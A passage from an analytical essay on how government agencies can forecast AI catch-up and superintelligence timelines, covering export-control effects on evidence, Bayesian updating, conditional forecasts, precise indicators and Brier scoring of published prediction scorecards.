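Export controls affect the lag that officials use to judge them. Suppose that Chinese developers are ten months behind at the end of 2027. Without the new rule on renting chips abroad, the probability of a lag that long might be 0.6 if copying is slow and 0.2 if it is quick. The ratio is 3, which raises the probability of slow copying from 50 to 75 per cent. With the rule in force, the lag might be nearly as likely either way, at 0.7 and 0.5, which raises the probability only to 58 per cent. An analyst who forgot the rule would overestimate how hard copying is in itself, and officials might then relax the rule because it seemed unnecessary.

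Analysts should also judge a new policy by how it changes the odds, rather than treat it as evidence. In 1962, Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. In Zlotnick's example, a mechanical analyst raises the odds of missiles after the warning, because a president is more likely to give one if missiles are on the way. But Kennedy hoped the warning would lower those odds. Zlotnick advises judging the effect directly, by asking what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it. Similarly, when Washington imposes a new chip rule, analysts should focus on how much it will slow copying, even though officials may have imposed it because they feared quick copying.

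Evidence also goes out of date when policy changes. Readings from before 19 November 2026 come from a period when developers could rent advanced chips abroad much more freely. They will remain useful for a while, because models trained on those chips will keep appearing, but they should gradually count for less. Schweitzer's team handled ageing evidence by recalculating with only the items from a recent period of fixed length and occasionally updating the starting probabilities.

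Conditional forecasts would help officials more than a single number. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how an outcome would change under different policies, so an agency might make two forecasts of the lag at the end of 2027, one if the controls stay and one if Washington lifts them. Only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.

The British scenarios avoid the problem by assuming no intervention from the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. American analysts can't easily do the same, because American policy is one of the main influences on how fast China catches up. The forecast itself could also have an effect, because Beijing might decide to race if it learned that American agencies considered superintelligence likely.

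### Writing the predictions down first

Heuer's advice to write down in advance what would change one's mind helps only if the indicators are precise. Early in 2025, Newman listed his in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* His signs of fast progress included at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and OpenAI's o3 model consistently impressing people. Both are reasonable, but an optimist and a sceptic could look at the same year and disagree about whether either had happened.

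A prediction needs a date, a source of data and a rule for deciding the outcome before an agency can score it. "Followers will catch up quickly" has none of these, so an agency could instead write "By 30 June 2027, CAISI will report an open-weight model that scores at least as high on PortBench as Claude Mythos Preview did."

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such predictions, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Friedman's officials averaged about 0.35 on statements they gave a 90 per cent chance, so they would have done better by answering 50 per cent.

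Nobody can score "copying is slow" directly, but people who believe it and people who believe copying is quick can each give probabilities for events with a clear outcome. The analyst can then use those probabilities in Bayes' rule instead of guessing them. If believers in slow copying give the PortBench event a 30 per cent chance and believers in quick copying give it 75 per cent, and it happens, the odds move by a factor of 2.5 towards quick copying. If it doesn't happen, they move by a factor of 2.8 towards slow copying. Neither side can give a high probability to every outcome, because the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 per cent.

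The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of more than 400 people's predictions about AI in 2025. The middle forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The survey therefore gave little reason to prefer either view, as one would expect if both groups largely agree about the near term.

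Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* acknowledges that the survey reflects something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. An agency should let sceptics choose some of the questions, and should ask only questions on which the two sides give clearly different probabilities. It should also not let forecasters do the scoring. The organiser of the 2025 survey decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

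Published scorecards vary in how informative they are. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't easily tell whether that record is good, because a forecaster can score many hits by predicting likely events. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

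Most national security organisations do not collect such records. According to Friedman, the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted systematic scoring because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Outside government, RAND has closed a public forecasting programme with several thousand participants. An agency could begin privately with a few dozen questions that will have answers within six months. This would show whether its analysts were overconfident, though a good record on six-month questions would not prove that they could forecast superintelligence.
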